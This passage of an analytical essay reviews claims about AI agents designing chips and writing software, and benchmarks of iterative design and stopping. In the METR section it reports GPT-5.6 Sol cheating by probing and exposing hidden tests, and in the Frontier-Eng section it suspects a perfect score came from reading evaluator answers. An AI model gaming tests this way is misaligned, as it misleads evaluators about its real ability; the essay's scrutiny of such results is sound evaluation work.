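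Hsu mentions an earlier series of ten runs in which the agent made an average of 2.8 logic errors per run but still produced a valid layout every time. If those results hold up in review, they are better evidence of reliability than anything Verkor has published, since ten successes in ten runs put the lower bound on the success rate at 74%. They also suggest that the agent needs its loop of testing and repair, because most first drafts of the code must have contained errors.

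Hsu says he used roughly four orders of magnitude fewer tokens than Design Conductor. That comparison depends on a token count for VerCore, which Verkor never gave. Hsu's runs used about 25 million tokens, so even if VerCore took 50 billion, the difference would be a factor of 2,000, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

A low price does not rule out the possibility that an agent recalled existing designs. RISC-V processors are popular teaching examples, and many designs are freely available online. Hsu's agent used an existing configuration for a RISC-V processor on ASAP7 as a template for its layout. Verkor's team responded to the same objection about VerCore with a different kind of chip.

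### A chip that nobody had built

In *Design Conductor 2.0* (May 2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin presented four designs from a new version of their agent. They acknowledge the objection that the models behind the first version may have seen RISC-V processors in training, but call it specious. VerTQ, the most ambitious of the new designs, is a better answer to the objection because, as far as the team knows, nobody had built hardware for the method it implements. That method, TurboQuant, compresses the working memory a language model builds up as it processes a text. Google had announced it in March.

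VerTQ contains 5,129 arithmetic units and took about 80 hours. Verkor left more open this time. It asked the agent to consider how to structure the block and what its interfaces should be, and offered its "current thinking" as a starting point. People still chose the target FPGA (a chip whose logic users can reprogram after manufacture), the 125 MHz clock, the number formats and the language model for the demonstration. They also supplied an existing software version of TurboQuant as a reference.

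The test of VerTQ was less exact than the test of VerCore. The agent used less precise arithmetic than the reference software to save space, so the two gave slightly different results even when the design was correct. The agent had to investigate each difference and decide whether it was a bug or a reasonable trade-off. Most were trade-offs, but one came from an error in a unit that calculates exponentials, and the agent replaced its formula with a more accurate one. This fix is a convincing example of revision, but the test relied on the agent to judge which errors in its own design were acceptable.

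The simulation was also slow. It covered all 36 layers of the language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens instead of the 32,000 the team wanted. Small errors that are harmless over 64 tokens might matter over a much longer text.

The other three designs were an encryption core, a unit that adds and subtracts numbers, and a new function for an existing network switch. Krishna and colleagues call all of this work autonomous, but they print the instructions people gave. Two of the four sets of instructions contain a passage marked "(Later on)". For the adder, people first asked for 500 MHz, then changed the chip and raised the target to 800 MHz. The agent reached 896 MHz.

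Verkor later told the agent to make a second version of the encryption core, for ASAP7. The instruction said that the first version's lookup tables, which are central to the encryption, would be too slow and that the agent would need to pipeline them deeply. The agent then split the tables into many small stages, and Krishna and colleagues remark that it chose a very different structure for this version. But people had supplied the main idea, and the agent worked out the details. Outsiders can see this only because Verkor published its instructions, which few companies do.

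The four designs were selected from a larger number of test tasks, and readers don't know how the rest turned out. VerTQ supports claim 1. It also goes further towards claim 3 than VerCore did, because the agent wrote most of its own tests and worked out the structure from a looser description. But an accelerator for one algorithm is a modest project by industry standards. In *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Nvidia's Bill Dally calls designing a whole graphics processor from a prompt a distant goal.

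### Redwood's specification

Architect Labs claims to have gone further than Verkor. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's AI system worked from a specification written by two architects. It generated the accelerator's performance model, test environments, formal proofs and kernels, as well as its logic and firmware, "with no human intervention below the specification".

The last three words of that claim matter as much as they do in the vendors' levels of autonomy. Architect Labs also reports that its system could verify a change to the specification and deploy it to hardware within 48 hours, which is useful but means that the specification did not stay fixed. If the architects changed it after seeing how the hardware behaved, they were part of the loop, and each change was an intervention in the sense used here. The claim would still be true, because they changed only the specification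 and nothing below it.

*EdgeALM* (2026) describes a similar arrangement more explicitly. Agents wrote and optimised the software for a new accelerator and tested it on an FPGA, while people set the goals, monitored progress and decided whether the procedure needed to change. *EdgeALM* claims less autonomy than *Redwood* does, but people may have had much the same role in both projects.

Every block of Redwood reached 95% coverage. Coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests have exercised, and it does not show that the chip behaved correctly in them. Formal proofs are stronger because they establish that the logic always satisfies a given statement, but someone has to write a statement that captures what the specification means. If one system writes the logic, the tests and the proofs, it can misread the specification the same way in all three, and the tests and proofs will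 not reveal the mistake.

The working hardware makes a serious error of this kind less likely. A small version, Redwood Nano, runs Llama and Qwen language models with billions of parameters on an FPGA, and these models would soon produce nonsense if its arithmetic were badly wrong. In this respect Redwood has passed a harder test than VerCore or VerTQ.

Redwood's efficiency is more doubtful. Architect Labs says that the chip would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, at a little over half the power. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Buntz (2026) explains in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that the company is comparing a real product with a model of a chip that does not exist. It measured its design on an FPGA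 running at 250 MHz and used the results to estimate how the chip would perform if Samsung manufactured it on an 8-nanometre process.

Even an accurate projection would not show how good the AI system is at design. Redwood is built only to run a model for a single user at low power and with very little delay. *Redwood* names specialisation as the main remaining way to get more performance per watt, and the architects presumably chose what to specialise in. Comparing the chip with a more general Nvidia product cannot separate the architects' contribution from the system's. That would require a comparison with a human team's design from the same specification.

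### A compiler by sixteen agents

Software does not have to be manufactured, so outsiders can test the finished product themselves. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, released a compiler for the programming language C that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. This one can compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

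In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen agents worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and released the task. A simple loop then started a new session. No agent was in charge, and each chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem.

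The agents generated 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code has far fewer tokens than that, so most of their output must have been reasoning, tests and code they later replaced.

Carlini did not compare the agents with a control, but a comparison with independent first drafts would add little for a program of this size, because no single session could have written the whole compiler. It is harder to know how much of the success came from reacting to tests and how much from writing familiar components. C compilers are among the most studied programs, and a model without internet access can still draw on its training. But Carlini had set the same project for every earlier Claude 4 model. Most Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.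 Those models were presumably trained on material about compilers too, so recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What Carlini did during the project

Carlini describes agent teams as working "without active human intervention". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) sensibly qualifies this in its headline. Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, which he kept changing while they worked. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, he set up an automatic check that stopped agents from merging such changes.

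Carlini's largest contribution came when the agents got stuck on compiling Linux. Until then they had worked through separate failing tests and small programs, so each agent could take a different one. Linux was a single task, and all sixteen agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's work. Carlini wrote a test that compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest, which were the majority, with GCC, an established C compiler. If the result ran, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the test could move some of those files back to GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different group of files.

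That is an intervention, and it changed the structure of the search. Claim 2 requires the system itself to divide a large problem into parts that separate workers can solve. It also requires the system to decide when to stop, which the agents never had to do because Carlini's loop restarted them indefinitely. One agent did end its loop, but only by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it. The compiler is therefore strong evidence that agents can write and repair a large program over many rounds, but only inside a loop that an expert kept rebuilding.

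### What others found in the code

The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, including one that GCC's developers use, and it compiles many well-known programs besides Linux. Carlini also lists its faults. Even with every optimisation switched on, its output runs less efficiently than GCC's output with none. The demonstration used GCC's own tools for the last steps of building a program, because the agents' versions were still faulty. GCC also has to compile the code for the first stage of starting Linux on one family of processors, because that code must fit in 32 kilobytes and the agents' compiler produced over 60. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke what already worked.

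*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed. He saw the project as automating implementation, which in his view makes design and stewardship more important.

In the LessWrong post about Verkor, a contributor to LLVM and the Rust compiler also calls the project very impressive, but makes the more specific criticism that the compiler accepts programs with the simplest errors and gives programmers almost no help in finding them. The evaluator is probably the reason. Linux and the other programs in Carlini's account already compile, so a compiler that never rejects anything can still build all of them. Error messages are among a compiler's most important features for people writing new code, because they make mistakes constantly. Hardly any test measured how the compiler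 handles such mistakes, so the agents had little reason to work on it.

This is consistent with Carlini's statement that the compiler is not a replacement for a real one. Outsiders could criticize the compiler because he published the code. In effect, they gave it the independent check that VerCore and Redwood lack, and they found a serious gap that a 99% pass rate had not revealed.

### A browser and a supervised port

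A month earlier, in January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, announced a larger project: hundreds of agents had worked for about a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. Programmers who downloaded the code soon reported that it did not compile. They also found that it relied on components from Servo, an open-source browser engine, although Cursor had described its own engine as built from scratch. After Cursor repaired the build, the browser could display real web pages, with visible faults.

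The dispute was mostly about the announcement. Building a browser that displays pages is a considerable achievement for agents, even with borrowed components. But a million lines of code only measures how much the agents wrote, and the code failed when outsiders first tried the most basic test of whether it worked. Carlini's claim that his compiler could build Linux was easier to check and held up better.

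In a July 2026 project, Jarred Sumner used AI agents, supervised by one engineer, to port Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting suits agents particularly well because the old program already does what the new one should. It therefore serves as a complete specification, and its existing tests can serve as the evaluator. In Willison's summary, Lattner also counts rewriting and translating code among the jobs that are passing to AI. A supervised port can't show that agents work well alone, but it may be more typical of how companies will use them.

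### The cases compared

The table covers the five cases with enough published detail to compare.

| | VerCore | Hsu's processors | VerTQ | Redwood | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 219 words, including the outline of the architecture | 50–100 lines for each run | About a page, with the structure left open | By two architects | A short description of the goal and some design choices |
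| Evaluator | Spike and layout tools; tests by the agent | Spike, 40 standard tests and layout tools | Existing software version; tests by the agent | Tests and proofs by the AI system; commercial and in-house tools | Public test suites, GCC and real programs; further tests by Carlini |
| Human input during the run | Ended the run | None | None listed | None below the specification | New tests, assigned roles and a new way to divide the work |
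| Independent check | None reported | None; the agent could use every test | None reported | Runs real models, in the company's own tests | Outsiders can run and read the code |
| All runs reported? | No | The four runs, plus a summary of ten earlier ones | No; one of four designs chosen from many | One design | One project, plus a summary of earlier models |
| Who reports | The developer | An independent researcher | The developer | The developer | A researcher at the model's developer |

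Of the projects in the table, the C compiler has both the most reported human input during the run and the best independent check. More input is reported partly because Carlini wrote down what he did, while the companies' accounts concentrate on what their systems did. The table therefore doesn't show that his agents were less capable than Verkor's or Architect Labs'.

None of the five compared its agent with independent attempts at an equal budget. That comparison would be expensive and not very informative for a 100,000-line compiler, but cheap for a small processor. Hsu's five-stage design cost $2.59, so twenty fresh runs would cost about $52. A researcher could spend the same budget on independent drafts written without test results, keep some of the 40 standard tests hidden until the end, and compare the CoreMark scores of the designs that pass.

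## What do benchmarks of iterative design measure, and what do they leave out?

A controlled experiment on one small processor would be weak evidence about other kinds of design. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, so researchers can compare many systems on the same work. Several benchmarks now cover parts of unsupervised design. The best of them measure how much an agent improves a design's score on a fixed test. None of those discussed here scores the agent's decision to stop or counts the human work behind a result.

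### The best design within a budget

The battery-charging task described earlier is one of 47 in *Frontier-Eng*, which defines each task as a triple

τ = (*C*, *x*₀, *E*).

The context *C* is everything the agent may read but not change, such as the specification and reference data. The starting design *x*₀ is feasible but usually naive. The evaluator *E* is frozen and returns the two values from the battery example, *v* for feasibility and *s* for the score. In round *t* the agent *A* proposes

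*x*ₜ = *A*(*C*, *H*ₜ₋₁),

where *H*ₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier designs and their results, or the part of it that the harness shows the model. The outcome of a run is *s*\*, the best feasible score within the budget *B*.

The tasks in *Frontier-Eng* come from engineering competitions, academic test suites, university coursework, industrial simulators and domain experts. They include GPU kernels, factory schedules, robot arms, holograms, trusses and chemical reactions. A truss's weight and a cipher's speed have no common unit, so *Frontier-Eng* ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks. Each of the nine models had 100 rounds per task in the OpenEvolve harness. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63, GLM-5 with 4.34 and DeepSeek V3.2 with 4.76. The gap between the first two is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is better, because its average rank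 differed by more than 2 between its two runs.

Ranks also don't show how well or badly a model did. GPT-5.4 never improved on the starting design in seven of the 47 tasks, including all three on structures. For one truss with 45 bars, Opus 4.6 cut the weight from about 5,400 units to 970, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 5,400. GPT-5.4 ranked last on that task, but it would also have ranked last if its truss had been only one unit heavier than the next model's.

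At least one of the top scores needs checking. The task is to write a program that predicts the protein levels of single cells from their RNA. Seven of the nine models failed to improve on the starting score of 0.547, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.732, but GPT-5.4 scored exactly 1. The score combines correlation and error against measurements the program is not supposed to see, so 1 should mean a perfect prediction. A perfect prediction is hard to believe because RNA does not fully determine protein levels and the measurements are noisy. The program may have obtained the correct answers from the fixed address where the evaluator downloads them, or it may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Someone would have to read the program to find out.

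A high score may also come from one good rewrite instead of many revisions. In MallocLab, a well-known university exercise, students write a program that allocates computer memory efficiently. Opus 4.6 replaced the whole starting program in a single step and scored 97 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B failed when it tried such large rewrites and stopped at 53, but under ShinkaEvolve it added one feature at a time and reached 86. The 86 is better evidence of iterative design than the 97, because MallocLab solutions are probably in the training data and Opus 4.6 hardly needed the test results.

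### Diminishing returns

*Frontier-Eng* also ran GPT-OSS-120B for 500 rounds on every task and recorded each round that beat the best score so far. The frequency of these improvements was roughly proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number. They also became smaller, with the *k*-th improvement on a task roughly 1/*k* the size of the first. The median task had seven improvements.

That median fixes the scale of the first pattern. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 is 6.8, so the chance of an improvement in round *t* must be close to 1/*t* itself. The expected number of improvements between rounds *a* and *b* is then about

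ln(*b*/*a*).

Going from 100 to 200 rounds adds about 0.7 of an improvement (ln 2). The next 0.7 takes another 200 rounds, and the 0.7 after that takes 400.

The second pattern makes those extra rounds even less valuable. A typical run has had about five improvements by round 100, which add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.3 times the size of the first. The sixth would be about one sixth the size of the first, so the second hundred rounds add about 0.7 × 1/6 ≈ 0.12 times the first improvement, which is 5% of what the first hundred added.

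Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), the project's home page, suggests that the 1/*t* pattern may be universal across engineering, but the data come from one model in one harness. The researchers also fixed the exponent at −1 before fitting, so the good fits (*R*² of 0.84 and 0.83) show that the data are compatible with the two patterns, but another exponent might fit better. The harness also matters. In a separate comparison, GPT-OSS-120B typically made its last improvement 30% of the way through a run under ABMCTS and 64% under ShinkaEvolve.

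A more basic difficulty is that best-of-*n* sampling, which learns nothing from earlier attempts, also produces the 1/*t* pattern that *Frontier-Eng* found. It draws designs independently from the same source and keeps the one that scores best. After *t* draws, each design is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one set a new record is 1/*t*. Over 500 draws, the expected number of records is 6.8, and the agent's median was seven.

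GPT-OSS-120B may still have done more than guess. In the experiment on splitting the budget, one long chain did better than many short ones. Independent guesses would do equally well however they were grouped, so something in the longer chains seems to have helped, at least on those ten tasks. But the frequency of improvements isn't evidence of this, and a benchmark that reports only best-so-far curves can't show whether gains came from revision or from repeated lucky guesses.

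### EngDesign and the visible grader

An older benchmark more directly compares one attempt with several. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks from nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics and analogue circuits. For each task, a script simulates the design and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate of twelve models, at 34.4%. Most failures involved missing domain knowledge or a broken constraint, and arithmetic errors were much rarer.

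Guo and colleagues then gave four models ten rounds each on 71 of the tasks. After each round, the model received its previous design with the evaluation results and a request to improve it. By the tenth round, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks. The analogue circuits still failed. All of these models are now well over a year old, so the figures are useful for understanding the method, not for judging current ability.

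Part of the rise from 34% to 60% would have happened without any feedback. In the first experiment, o3 attempted each task three times independently and passed 34.4% of attempts on average. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed all three attempts on 61% and one or two on the other 39%. Its average pass rate on those tasks was therefore between 74% (0.61 + 0.39 × 1/3) and 87% (0.61 + 0.39 × 2/3). Dividing 34.4% by these rates gives the share of all tasks that o3 passed at least once without feedback, which was between 40% and 46%.

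Three blind attempts per task were therefore enough to pass at least 40% of the tasks, and ten would probably have passed more. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so the difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A best-of-ten result on the same 71 tasks would have shown how much the feedback helped.

The script that graded o3's designs also produced the scores and logs o3 used to revise them, so the benchmark had no independent check. A controller that passes after ten rounds may be well designed, or it may have been adjusted until it just met the particular conditions in the script. The benchmark could distinguish these cases by testing the final controller under a few conditions held back during the revisions, such as a different load or a noisier sensor.

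### Machines from a game and engineering workflows

BesiegeField tests whether agents can build machines that move. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, 2025) adapted it from the video game *Besiege*, in which players assemble vehicles and catapults from standard parts. The agent writes a program that specifies which part to attach where, and the game simulates the machine. The seven task families include travelling, throwing a boulder and lifting a load.

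Agents with simulation feedback did better than agents that designed a machine in one attempt. Agents could learn what to repair from a record of what had happened, such as a part breaking or the machine veering off, while a single score only showed which machine was better. Many failures came from details. An agent might describe a sensible catapult and then attach the arm to the wrong block.

The study also had a small group of people without expertise in the game attempt representative tasks. They found the tasks difficult too, but they switched between planning, quick trials and large redesigns, while the agents usually kept making local edits to their first idea. Knowing when to give up on an idea is part of claim 2, and few benchmarks test it. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newest models available. They also warn that the benchmark is not direct evidence of real engineering ability,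 since it omits materials, tolerances, safety margins and cost.

Other benchmarks measure whether an agent can operate engineering software. *EngiAI* (Molinari, Felten and colleagues, 2026) tests systems of several agents on workflows that combine simulation, document search and preparation for manufacturing. Its requests are phrased in seven styles, some of which require the agent to resolve an ambiguous term, follow a condition or remember an earlier value. *EngiWorld* (2026) covers six types of task in professional design programs, including optimisation under constraints and a type that gives the agent a computer with no engineering software installed. An agent needs these skills to work alone, but it can follow a workflow perfectly without improving a design.

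### Code that has to keep growing

The benchmarks that score repeated rounds of design keep the goal fixed while the design changes, but real requirements change too. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent must keep extending its own earlier work. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own files from the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests.

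In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. This measure is strict because each checkpoint repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of core functions counted.

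Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code, whether or not it worked. They give each function a mass of

CC × √(lines of code),

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. *Erosion* is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. It rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one large function instead of dividing the work among smaller ones. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

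Human code deteriorates too, but less often. Erosion rose in 53% of 473 human-maintained Python projects. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. The comparison is rough, because the human projects do different things and a checkpoint may involve more or less work than a step in a project's history.

A prompt that told GPT 5.5 to avoid such code, by listing bad habits, cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the prompts that Orlanski and colleagues tried, the code usually started out cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without them.

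These results show how bad revisions accumulate when an agent has to build on its latest version, much as new features kept breaking old ones in Carlini's compiler. *Frontier-Eng* cannot detect this because its harness keeps the best version, so a bad revision wastes only one round. The agents in SlopCodeBench also decided when to end each session, within a time limit but with no limit on turns or cost. Some checkpoints must therefore have failed because an agent wrongly considered its work finished, but the scores do not separate these from checkpoints that it could not have passed anyway.

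### Time horizons and expert judgement

The best-known measure of how much agents can do alone is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish such a task in twenty minutes, with many revisions or with none.

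In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and got three very different results, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
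| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The suite has few tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, so a handful of attempts can change the estimate substantially. Discarding the cheating attempts also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR still concludes, partly from other benchmark scores, that the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

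When a benchmark measures iterative design, hiding a test from the agent is not enough to keep it independent, because an agent that can submit many versions has many chances to probe the evaluator. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

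Expert judgement avoids some of these problems, since a specialist can reject work that passes every test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents worked on two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents carried out the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both of the agents' studies. Someone who has answered the same question knows where the difficulties are and can see whether a conclusion follows from the experiments. They may also favour their own approach, and two studies are too few to estimate a success rate. Expert judgement is best for open-ended work, where part of the task is deciding what a good result would be.

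### What each yardstick covers

The table compares five of these benchmarks and expert judgement by what they score. An agent may well make decisions that a benchmark doesn't score, such as choosing its own tests.

| | One-shot quality | Gain per round | Choice of tests | Stopping | Human input | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier-Eng* | No | Yes | No | No; fixed budget | No | No |
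| EngDesign | Yes | Yes, on 71 tasks | No | No; ten rounds | No | No; the agent sees the grader's results |
| BesiegeField | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SlopCodeBench | At the first checkpoint | Yes, as requirements grow | No | No; the agent stops freely | No | Yes, hidden tests |
| METR's time horizons | No | No | No | No | No; human time only sets the scale | Partly; the model exposed some hidden tests |
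| Expert judgement | Possible | Only with a full record | Possible | Possible | Only with a full record | Yes, if the experts did not guide the work |

The columns for choice of tests, stopping and human input contain no plain "yes". Claims 2 and 3 depend on choice of tests and stopping, but claim 1 does not. Combining scores from several benchmarks would not provide the missing evidence, because the claim is about a single system doing all of it in the same run. One agent might be good at revising designs and another at choosing tests.

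### A benchmark for the whole claim

The fast-charging task illustrates what a fuller benchmark would measure. *Frontier-Eng* already has two versions of it, one using the simplified cell model and the other a more detailed one. Opus 4.6 came second of nine on the simplified version and last on the detailed one. These were single, separate runs, but the difference is a reason not to judge design ability with only one evaluator.

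In the fuller version, the agent must charge a particular cell from 10% to 80% as quickly as possible, within limits on temperature, lithium plating and ageing. The starting profile takes 45 minutes. The agent has a budget of $1,000, which also covers its computing. A run of the simplified model costs $1, a run of the detailed model costs $20, and charging a real cell once costs $100. The agent can stop at any time, and any money left over counts in its favour.

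The final test happens after the agent stops. A laboratory charges new cells with the chosen profile several hundred times, measures how much capacity they lose, and opens them to look for lithium metal. The agent could not have bought this test. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the agent's, which prevents the kind of probing that METR found.

The next table lists the measurements. The results are invented, and charging times are medians from the final test unless the table says otherwise.

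| What to measure | How to measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the design | Put the final profile through the hidden test | 35 minutes |
| Contribution of iteration | Test a one-shot profile and the best of *n* independent profiles, with the same total spending for best-of-*n* | One-shot: 41 minutes; best-of-*n*: 37 minutes |
| Error of the visible tests | Compare the agent's last simulated result with the hidden test | Simulated: 32 minutes; measured: 35 |
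| Gain per dollar | Save the best profile at several points and test them all after the run | 39 minutes at $100; 36 at $300; 35 at $450 |
| Choice of tests | Repeat the runs with a fixed schedule of tests at the same cost | 36 minutes |
| Stopping | Let a copy of each run continue after the agent stops | Stopped at $450; 34.5 minutes at $1,000 |
| Reliability | Run the agent at least ten times and report every run | 8 of 10 profiles stay within the limits |
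| Human input | Record hours and decisions before, during and after the runs | 60 hours, none and 3 hours |
| Human baseline | Give battery engineers the same task, tools and prices | 34 minutes |

With these numbers, the agent cut the charging time by 10 minutes. The model's first answer accounts for 4 of them, and the chance to try many profiles accounts for another 4. Iteration accounts for the remaining 2, including 1 from the agent's choice of tests. Without the two controls, readers would probably credit all 10 minutes to the agent's revisions. If they saw only the simulated result, they would credit those revisions with 13.

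Continuing would have cost $550 and saved half a minute, so we can't judge the stopping result without knowing what half a minute is worth. The specification therefore has to state that value before the run starts.

The prices are arbitrary, and a different price list could produce a different winner. But a fixed budget of 100 rounds is also an arbitrary price list, in which every test costs the same and unused rounds are worth nothing. Researchers can reduce the problem by running the task at two price levels. An agent with good judgement should charge fewer real cells when each one costs $300 than when it costs $100. If its behaviour does not change, it is probably following a habit and ignoring the cost.

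Two additions would test abilities that the basic version leaves out. In the first, which borrows from SlopCodeBench, the customer asks the agent after it has finished for a profile that also works at 5 °C, where plating is a greater risk. The agent has to continue from its own files. Researchers can compare its result with that of a fresh run given the new requirement from the start. If the fresh run does better for the same money, the agent's earlier work hindered it.

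The second addition is for claim 3. The agent receives only the customer's complaint that the tool takes too long to charge, access to the customer's records, and a way to ask the customer questions. It must write the specification and choose the limits itself. The customer can say what they want as part of the task, but the record must include their answers, because a customer who says "six stages would be fine" has contributed to the design. Battery engineers who have not seen the final profile then judge whether the specification fits the need.

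The hidden test is the expensive part because the laboratory has to age three cells for each profile. Ten runs each of the agent, the one-shot control, best-of-*n* and the fixed schedule, plus five engineers, produce 45 profiles. That requires 135 cells, and more if the laboratory also tests the profiles saved during the runs. A cheaper version could use a third simulator for most of the hidden tests and real cells for a random sample. Its results would be weaker wherever the simulators share an error, but the sample would give some idea of how often that happens.

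## How could an agent's decision to stop be scored?

Scoring a decision to stop requires a standard for when a design is finished, and most design problems have none. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber listed the lack of a stopping rule among the properties of "wicked" problems, such as planning a motorway or a policy on crime. Someone solving an equation or a chess problem knows when the job is done, but a planner does not, because a better plan may always exist. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or when they decide the plan is good enough.

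Rittel and Webber thought most engineering problems were "tame" compared with problems like crime policy. A design task with a written specification and a simulator is tamer, because anyone can check whether a battery-charging profile respects its limits. But the search for a better profile has no natural end. If the best profile so far charges the battery in 35 minutes, running the simulator on it won't show whether a 34-minute profile exists or how many tests it would take to find one.

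In his 1978 Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon explained how people decide when to stop searching. They form an *aspiration level*, an idea of how good a solution they should find, and take the first one that reaches it. He called this *satisficing*. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. The alternative is to keep searching until the cost of searching further equals the expected return. Simon had worked out one such case himself, the sale of a house, but he objected that this method requires people to estimate costs and returns in situations already too complex for them.

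### Four ways a run can end

A run can end because the design meets the specification, because further gains would be too small to justify more work, because the task is impossible, or because the budget has run out. The agent decides to stop in the first three cases. In the fourth, the harness ends the run, which shows only that the agent did not choose to stop earlier.

A *premature stop* ends a run while required work is missing or a worthwhile gain is still possible. A *late stop* comes after the expected gain from another round has become too small to justify running it. The stent run may have reached that point before its last rounds.

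| Reason for stopping | What must be true | Premature stop | Late stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design meets the specification | The design has passed a valid test for every requirement | One requirement remains untested | The agent keeps polishing a design that needs no improvement |
| Further gains are not worth their cost | No untested idea promises enough for its price | The agent gives up with a promising idea untried | The agent pays for changes smaller than the noise |
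| The task is impossible | No design can meet every limit | The agent gives up on a task that is only hard | The agent spends the budget looking for a design that cannot exist |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends five separate conditions for ending an agent's loop: a verified goal, a cap on the number of steps, a spent budget, several rounds without progress, and a fatal error such as missing credentials. It counts only the verified goal as a success. That makes sense for fixing a bug, but an agent also succeeds when it correctly decides that a slightly faster battery profile isn't worth another $100. The guide recommends escalation when a run stops making progress. If that means asking a person, it is an intervention, so an unsupervised agent has to either start over or stop on its own.

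The harness also has to record how each run ended. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares how 17 agent frameworks decide whether to continue. Some use a cap or other rules in their own code, and others read the decision from the model's output. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run ends when the model writes text of the desired type without calling a tool. A model that describes its next test but doesn't call the simulator could end the run by accident. Other frameworks, such as Hugging Face's smolagents, have a special tool for submitting the final answer. A benchmark that scores decisions to stop needs a tool like this, with the reason for stopping as a required field, or it will count formatting errors as decisions to stop.

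In simpler work, agents can distinguish between having finished a task and being unable to complete it. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that searches documents to answer a question and stops when the evidence is sufficient or when it judges that the question cannot be reliably answered.

### When is another test worth its price?

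Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves an idealised version of the problem of weighing gains against costs. Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, and she must pay to open each one. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. For a designer, a box is an untested design, and opening it means testing it.

If all the boxes are alike, their rewards are independent and delay costs nothing, Pandora should continue until her best reward reaches a *reservation price* *z*, given by

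*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)],

where *c* is the cost of opening a box and *X* is the unknown reward. The right-hand side is the average gain from opening one more box for someone who already has *z*. At the reservation price, that gain exactly pays for the box.

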